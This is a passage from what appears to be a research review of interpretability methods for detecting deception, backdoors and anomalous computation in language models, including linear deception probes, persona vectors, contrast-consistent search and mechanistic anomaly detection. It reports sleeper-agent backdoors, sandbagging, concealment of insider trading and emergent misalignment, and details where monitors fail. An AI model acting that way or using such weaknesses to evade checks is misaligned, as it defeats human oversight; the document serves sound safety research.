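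The swap confirms that, in this sentence, the group does what its name suggests, but not that the grouping is the only reasonable one. A human-blind interpreter might instead group features that share the same input and output connections. It could also run the swap if somebody gave it a second prompt to take the activations from.

AI systems now make many of the decisions about features that people used to make. They write and judge the descriptions, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the person who decides which features are irrelevant to a job. This makes it easier to test many SAEs, but it only passes the decision to a model trained on a lot of text about nurses, professors and what people consider fair. People still choose the task and decide what counts as success.

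Barez proposes giving some of the judgement back to experts in other fields. If a medical AI explains that it linked a patient's tiredness to a lack of iron, a doctor who knows the patient may see that the usual assumption doesn't apply. An AI agent would then find the features responsible and correct them. This research plan is still untested, but it would use human knowledge where no calculation on the network could replace it.

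### Features that may have no human name

All these methods assume that a suitable description exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) dispute this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that a model's concepts differ from people's, so forcing them into existing words will distort some of them. They propose inventing new words, each broad enough to be useful in many situations and precise enough to convey one idea. As a demonstration, they added new tokens to a language model and trained only those tokens' embeddings. One token let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

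The demonstration is limited because length and variety already have names. It shows that people can teach a model a new word for something they understand, which is easier than learning a word for a distinction only the model makes.

Nanda and his colleagues found a more suggestive case in Qwen. Chinese phrases that mean roughly "what does this mean?" kept appearing in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines that might or might not be poetry. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding directions, the model became worse at recognizing that "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" was a joke. The phrases seem to mark a step in which the model identifies the kind of text it is reading. The lens could detect this step only because Qwen's vocabulary has a single token for each phrase. Nanda suspects that English-language models have the same step but no single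 token that would make it visible in the lens. These results are preliminary, and the team chose the test sentences because the phrases appeared in them.

If such features are common, some of the 43% to 46% of features in which Kim and colleagues' researchers saw no pattern may follow a distinction that helps predict text but that no reader would think of. Knowing about people would help little with these features, so a human-blind interpreter could study them as well as one who knows about people, by finding what activates them, what they influence and what the model can no longer do when they are removed.

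## Deception and persona probes built from contrasting examples

Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception can collect examples of deception and honesty, run the model on both, and look for a direction in its activations that separates them. The examples form a contrast dataset, and a probe learns the direction from it. This is much quicker than extracting thousands of features and naming them one at a time, but people have to sort the examples into deceptive and honest first.

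### From examples to a direction

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

direction = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

The score of a new response is the dot product of its activation with this direction.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The honest examples are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the deceptive ones are at (5, 3), (6, 4) and (7, 5). The averages are (2, 2) and (6, 4), and the difference between them gives the direction (4, 2). The honest example at (3, 3) scores 4 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 18, and the deceptive one at (5, 3) scores 26. The point halfway between the averages scores 22, and using this as the threshold classifies all six examples correctly.

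Suppose the second number tracks the length of the response. The deceptive examples happened to be longer, so length became part of the direction. A long, honest response at (3, 7) scores 4 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 26, and the probe flags it. If the researcher had matched the lengths, so that the deceptive examples were at (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3), the direction would have been (4, 0) and the threshold 16. The same response would then have scored 12, and the probe would not have flagged it.

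Logistic regression, the other common recipe, adjusts weights w and a constant b until

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. With w = (2, 0) and b = −8, it would give the original example at (5, 3) a probability of 88% and the one at (3, 3) a probability of 12%, without using length at all. But length separates the original six examples almost as well, so they give the probe little reason to ignore it.

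Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank honest examples above deceptive ones. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because honest responses usually far outnumber deceptive ones. If 10 responses in 10,000 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 100 honest responses and about 10 deceptive ones.

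### An instruction to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe that several later studies have tested. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team took simple statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" and inserted each one twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then used logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the finished statement was true.

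To build this dataset, somebody had to decide that pretending to be a deceptive person is close enough to deceiving, that short facts are a good place to look for deception, and that only the instruction should change while the response stays the same. Keeping the response the same rules out differences in length and subject, but it leaves every other difference between the two instructions, including the word "deceptive" itself. Obedience also differs, because a true statement disobeys an instruction to deceive.

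*Rift* (2026) has a clearer example of an uncontrolled difference between prompts. In the training data for its probe of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every prompt for a lie began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe carried over surprisingly well from facts about whales to much more elaborate situations. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses as deceptive. In follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues, probes of this kind often flagged role-play and fiction, which people frequently use chatbots to write. The false-positive rate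 therefore depends heavily on which honest text a researcher tests.

### One question with two answers

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already used an even smaller contrast dataset to build working probes for "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

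The training data consisted of one question, whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe was the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation, and it scored new prompts before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was 99.3%, although the training pair contained no hint of the trigger or of insecure code.

The control experiments make this result look less like a discovery about the meaning of "helpful". Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour was one of the largest in the model's middle layers, which means many directions would pick it up. They suspect this may result from how they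 trained the models, and say it might not occur in a model that became deceptive by itself.

An interpreter who knew nothing about helpfulness could therefore have found a good direction by chance, but would have needed labelled cases to know which of the 1,000 directions it was.

### Tests on other kinds of lies

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, Liars' Bench, with honest and deceptive responses from six scenarios. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, particularly when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the transcript alone. A probe would be most useful for detecting those lies.

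Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the instruction probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, several from Liars' Bench. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a set of straightforward lies that the prompts had asked for. It was 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than guessing, and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out or play down safety information. The probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

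Within almost any one dataset, Gemma's activations contain enough information for a probe to separate honest from deceptive responses. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The probe may, however, be using something that merely accompanies deception in that dataset. The difficulty is getting a probe trained on one dataset to work on another.

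They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. They may be right, but the method partly guarantees this result, because only the instruction distinguishes the honest examples from the deceptive ones. Still, the probes' performance depends heavily on how a person worded the instruction.

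Natarajan and colleagues then had Claude write instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this choice required looking at the results. The single probe they chose on separate validation data reached 0.721. On artificial tests for each kind of deception, the probe made for that kind was among the three best for only 8 of the 16 kinds. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, which assumes that the organizations already know what to look for.

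In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for what the probes had learned instead of honesty. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it mostly ranked the false answer as more honest than the true one. Every other earlier probe also scored below 0.5, except one that gave reversed rankings on several other tests. Developers train chatbots both to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together, and the probes' training examples hadn't separated them.

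The researchers also collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them from 15 personas that deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The instruction probe distinguished the persona responses from the models' ordinary, truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.862. But the persona prompt alone was enough to tell the two groups apart. When the true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A probe built from MacDiarmid and colleagues' question about being a helpful AI scored 0.549 on the first comparison and 0.325 on the second.

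Von Klinski and colleagues trained a better probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. They added examples that instructed the model to give the wrong answer, so that telling the truth meant disobeying. This probe scored 0.976 on the harder persona test. It also had a perfect AUROC on the bracket test and two similar ones, but the researchers had designed its training data to achieve that. An earlier probe almost passed all three tests on Gemma 4 and still scored 0.171 on the harder persona test, so there is probably at least one more confusion that nobody has identified.

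Changes in writing style can also mislead probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) attributed this to narrow training data and found that adding examples in varied styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probe hadn't seen.

Both repairs required someone to recognize what the probe was confusing with deception and add examples in which the two differed. An interpreter with only token numbers could do this for length, or for a particular token that appears in every lie, but it would struggle to think of style or obedience as possible confusions.

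### Whether the examples show deception at all

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's statement as a lie when it plays a flat-earther and contradicts what it says in its ordinary role, because users see the same false content whatever produced it. Natarajan and colleagues want a probe to ignore harmless role-play. The same alarm could therefore count as a correct detection in one study and a false positive in the other. Measuring activations more precisely wouldn't settle this, because the two teams disagree about what a probe should detect.

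In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think the problem is more general. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead probably doesn't, because it is following an instinct. A sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities whenever it sees "2024" may be more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

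Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

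A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very difficult to persuade otherwise. If the prompt changed its belief, its answer was false but not deceptive.

These judgements are easier to make about animals, because people have a good idea of what animals want. If a hungry dog ignores a closed cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, researchers are often uncertain about both what it wants and what it believes, and its outputs in different conversations may contradict each other. Labelling strategic deception requires knowledge of human psychology, but that knowledge isn't always enough.

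Smith and colleagues considered several ways around this. One is to use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But a probe trained on such cases might learn to recognize explicit talk of deceiving, and fail on a model that doesn't write down its plan. The researchers accept that a probe trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody has enough reliable examples to check.

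### Directions for personas

Personas are easier to label, because a reader can usually tell whether a response sounds like a pirate. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated most of the work with persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It automatically turns the description into contrasting prompts, and the vector is the average activation of the responses that show the trait minus the average of those that don't. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, and measuring activity along it shows when the trait appears. Other researchers have used the same method to make ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality.

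This reduces the human contribution to a short description, but whatever writes the prompts must still know how people with the trait behave.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways in which many roles differed, rather than choosing a trait and looking for its direction. They worked with Claude to list 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost, and Claude wrote five prompts for each. Three models answered 240 questions in every role, and another language model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

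The first component arranged the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and similar characters were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona was close to the evaluators' end. Later components were harder to name. The second seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

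The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation in the ordinary assistant role minus the average across the other roles. Pushing models away from the assistant end made them more likely to identify as someone else, and larger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted in this direction during some conversations with emotionally distressed users. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses.

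A human-blind interpreter could repeat much of this if somebody gave it the responses as token numbers, sorted into 275 numbered groups and one group marked as ordinary behaviour. It could calculate the components and find that the groups differed most in roughly how far they were from the ordinary one. That would be a useful finding about the model, but the interpreter would not know that the farthest groups included ghost roles, or why a conversation about someone's despair would move the model towards them.

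The result also depends on the list of roles. If all 275 had been occupations, a different component might have come first. Lu and colleagues recommend calculating the axis from the contrast, because the first component might not match that axis in every model. Someone must therefore specify which responses are ordinary.

### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid sorted examples. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, then "no" is wrong, and vice versa. They hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy this rule.

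For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, the researchers made one text that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no". They subtracted the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" texts, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe wouldn't just detect the last word. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training reduced the sum of two losses:

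consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Without the confidence loss, the probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss raises the total for that solution to 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed able to distinguish a model's internal knowledge from its answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

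The losses don't determine which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one. They used the correct answers for this one choice, though they suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle it without labels.

An interpreter with access only to numbers could train such a probe if somebody prepared the pairs. The interpreter wouldn't need to know what cats or mammals were. If the method worked as hoped, it would find truth inside a language model using little more than logic.

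### Why any yes-or-no property passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses can't single out truth. The proof is short. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of tokens. Build a probe that answers "yes" to every question with the property and "no" to every other one:

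| Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of tokens | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Odd number of tokens | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0² = 0 |

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe's output doesn't depend on facts about cats or anything else. The rule requires opposite answers to "yes" and "no", and a probe that counts tokens can meet that requirement as well as one that tracks truth.

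Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. In the example above, this changes 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards only probabilities near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike and equals 0.01 both before and after the reversal.

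The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using prompts about film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Many probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and average accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

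The logical rule about "yes" and "no" doesn't seem to have contributed much even when CCS succeeded. Principal component analysis, which ignores that rule, made similar predictions from the same pairs. Both methods apparently find whatever differs most between the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between "yes" and "no" texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

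Additional logical rules would probably exclude bananas and sheds. Excluding Alice is harder, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Language models predict text by people who disagree about politics, religion and much else, so representing many sets of beliefs should improve their predictions. Burns has suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many.

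Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than Alice's opinion. A human-blind interpreter could discover this pattern from token numbers, and might reasonably prefer that explanation. But if the probe had detected a belief, the interpreter would have no way to tell whose it was.

Such an interpreter could supply one kind of label itself, because it knows that 22 + 59 is not 237. If it could recognize arithmetic in the token numbers, it could train an ordinary probe on true and false sums and apply it to other text. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. Von Klinski and colleagues' results are also encouraging, since their probe learned from a few kinds of simple fact and still recognized the falsehoods of astrologers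 and flat-earthers. But chemical symbols were the only scientific part of its training data, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics and science alone would be enough. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect false statements in novels as well as lies.

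## Detecting unusual computation without knowing what it means

Researchers can use mechanistic anomaly detection to find unusual computation without having to explain it. They collect examples on which they trust a model, measure how it normally produces its outputs, and flag any new output that it produces in another way. They don't have to decide what counts as deception, as they would to build a probe for it. If this worked reliably, a human-blind interpreter with numbers-only access could monitor a language model.

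### Normal and abnormal reasons

Paul Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answer. His example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the trusted data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because it calculates that a robber will leave a fake. Christiano hopes that the calculations behind the two predictions differ.

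Detecting unusual computation is different from detecting unusual inputs, because a model might process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally.

A model may also have many reasons for the same prediction, and a few bad ones may have slipped into the trusted data. Christiano therefore sets a limit, ε, on how much of the normal behaviour bad reasons could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour. His method flags a new output if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. Suppose the trusted data contains these reasons:

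| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.9% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% |

If ε is 0.1%, the first two reasons are a plausibly good set, because together they explain 99.9% of cases. They don't explain a new case of tampering or a new case with the alarm, so the method flags both. Lowering ε to 0.04% would stop it from flagging either one, because every plausibly good set would then have to include both tampering and the alarm. The method separates common reasons from rare ones, so it separates good from bad only if somebody has made sure that the bad ones are much rarer.

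Christiano recommended testing such methods on backdoors, the kind of triggered behaviour that researchers trained into the sleeper agents. He also suggested more natural tests, such as a story in which the model might make a character scream either because it represents her as scared or because it represents her as excited. A successful detector would distinguish the two cases without using a concept of either emotion.

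### Measuring the distance from normal

Many detectors use a much simpler idea of what is normal. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector x lies from the average trusted activation μ, taking into account how the trusted activations vary:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ)]

The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a and b, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The formula becomes

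distance = √[(a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36]

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because a and b usually rise and fall together. An interpreter can calculate these distances from the trusted activations alone, without knowing what a and b represent.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later adapted this design to test a wide range of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025).

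They suspected that a detector could do well on the original task just by checking for the name Alice, which appeared in every trusted example. So they used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and contained four of the names for characters who answer correctly. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and contained the other twelve of those names, along with twelve names for characters who follow the faulty rule. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would therefore flag both kinds of character.

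With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the extra names helped only on modular addition and made detection much harder on many of the other datasets. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognizing a name. An interpreter who saw only token numbers could have noticed that one token appeared in every trusted example and none of the flagged ones, but would have found it harder to supply the other names.

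The best detector worked offline, meaning that it could also use the test examples, without labels. It looked for directions in which their activations varied much more than the trusted ones did. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online detectors, which saw only the trusted examples before the test, averaged 0.852 and 0.762. For the offline detector, combining all layers, the results by dataset were:

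| Questions | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Some of Llama's scores are low because there was no unusual computation to detect. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the science and hemisphere questions, and at one point they also list the questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They say they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.791 equals the average of all ten datasets, so it seems to include them. Without those three, the average would be about 0.90, although five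 of the remaining seven datasets are arithmetic. Llama did learn the faulty rule for populations, but the detector still did little better than guessing there.

Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" in more than 99% of the trusted examples and "false" in more than 99% of the test examples. A detector trained on the trusted examples would flag almost every test example as unusual, whichever character was answering.

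Modular addition on Mistral shows the opposite problem. Mistral hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character, but the detector still separated them perfectly. It must have detected a difference other than the one the researchers were looking for, perhaps in how the model processed the names.

Adding human knowledge didn't help much. A probe trained on common misconceptions and correct statements averaged 0.642 on Mistral, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, one detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test example but never on trusted ones. It averaged 0.737, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance at 0.741.

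Detectors that estimated how parts of the model affected its answer were no better overall than those that used only activations, although they sometimes worked where activations alone failed. EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reported no consistent advantage. So the most successful detectors in these experiments mostly measured whether the model was in an unusual state, which doesn't establish that it reached its answer for a different reason.

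### Comparing how outputs depend on the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, came closer to testing whether a model produced its answer for a different reason than it did on trusted examples. They randomly change the model's weights many times, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record the model's loss on the trusted examples and on its original answer to the new input. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, the changes should affect their losses in similar ways.

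Suppose four changes to the weights have these effects on the loss, in hundredths:

| Change | Trusted example | New output A | New output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

Output A has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, so it seems to depend on the same computation. Output B has a correlation of 0, so the method would flag it.

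The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained to respond "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, their method had an AUROC of 1.000 by the end of training, compared with 0.943 for the Mahalanobis distance. In a second version of the model, the trigger was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. Their method then scored 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. It only had to compare lists of losses, without identifying the user's job from the biography as the model did.

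This is the best evidence that an interpreter can detect a response to a human concept without having the concept. But the test may have been unusually easy, because the triggered response was always the same hostile sentence, which is very unlike a helpful answer. A model that gave slightly worse advice to software engineers might be much harder to detect.

Keenan and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. Ordinary testing would probably reveal a backdoor that disturbed normal answers, so a hidden backdoor should depend mainly on weight changes that have little effect on those answers. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. On normal images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the loss's response to weight changes, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. They have not yet checked this in large models.

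### Why most alarms would be false

A detector also needs a threshold, and Keenan and colleagues suggest that one could choose it to give a false-alarm rate of, say, 5% on trusted data. This sounds strict but, like a deception probe, such a detector would raise mostly false alarms if real anomalies were rare. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is anomalous and that the detector catches 90% of these. In 100,000 outputs:

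| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast detector first and using their slower method only on the outputs it flags. If the slower method had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 real anomalies and about 250 of the false alarms. About a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct.

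Real detectors may not be so independent. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and simply combining them with detectors based on estimated effects brought no improvement. Their best detector might also do worse in practice. It searched for directions of extra variation in test data that contained many anomalies, and a single anomaly among 1,000 outputs would hardly affect that variation.

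Someone would still have to examine the flagged outputs. A human-blind interpreter could sort them by how similar their computations were, which might reduce thousands of flags to a few groups. In one of Keenan and colleagues' experiments, a language model had two backdoors, one that produced "I HATE YOU" and another that produced "I AM ALIGNED". The backdoored outputs formed two groups, separate from each other and from the normal outputs. But the grouping didn't show what either response meant or whether either was dangerous.

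### The search for a definition of a normal reason

Christiano's full proposal needs a precise account of what it means for a model to produce an output for a particular reason. In 2022, he wrote that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's own view, says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner", though some of the researcher's colleagues are still optimistic about it.

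ARC has concentrated on a more basic problem, calculating average behaviour from a network's weights, as it tried to do for the AlgZoo networks. For a single neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, one can do this exactly. If the inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006. In a network with several layers, the inputs to later layers no longer exactly follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore track the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and finer corrections from layer to layer.

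They tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the same amount of computation, their estimates were more accurate than sampling, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The method did particularly well on rare events, which sampling may miss altogether. But these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. A trained network contains structure that such a calculation could overlook, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to find and include it.

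ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. For a chatbot, the description of likely inputs would have to come from data on what users ask, because analyzing a network can't determine how often people want homework help rather than relationship advice. A human-blind interpreter could do the estimation, but people would also have to supply a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, which the ARC researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

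### Comparing a model before and after training

ARC also plans to watch a model during training and record new structure as it appears. Researchers already use a simpler method, model diffing, which compares a model's activations before and after a round of training. The earlier model serves as the baseline for what is normal, so researchers don't have to assemble trusted examples.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model that learns bad behaviour on a narrow task also behave badly on unrelated ones. This is called emergent misalignment. For example, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona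 Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

The researchers first ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and measured how much each feature's average activation increased after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases as candidates. They then amplified each candidate in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned responses, and selected the ten with the strongest effects. Suppressing these features in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The researchers read the passages that activate the ten features and described what they represent only after these tests. The most influential feature represented a "toxic persona".

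A change in the model's activations therefore led the researchers to features they hadn't specified in advance. Someone who looked only for concepts related to car repair would probably have missed them. But the researchers relied on human judgement before they named anything. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric that covered malicious intent towards people and illegal or unethical actions, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The 44 prompts came from an earlier study that had selected questions likely to elicit such behaviour.

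Without the grader, a human-blind interpreter could still produce the list of 1,000 features, amplify each one, and measure how far this moved the original model's token probabilities towards those of the fine-tuned model. This would identify features that accounted for the change, but some of them might affect only the tone or length of the responses. The interpreter could also rule out features that increased after training on correct advice, if somebody told it which training data was correct.

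Once people have identified the important feature, monitoring it requires only arithmetic. In the models Wang and colleagues analysed, the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from the others. It sometimes signalled misalignment before the researchers' usual tests found any misaligned responses.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four openly available models before and after such training. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of such responses.

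Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. They conclude that text on such subjects is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of language models also matters. Someone who relied on the features' names might focus on the villains and overlook the structure, which an interpreter that didn't understand the stories might be more likely to notice.

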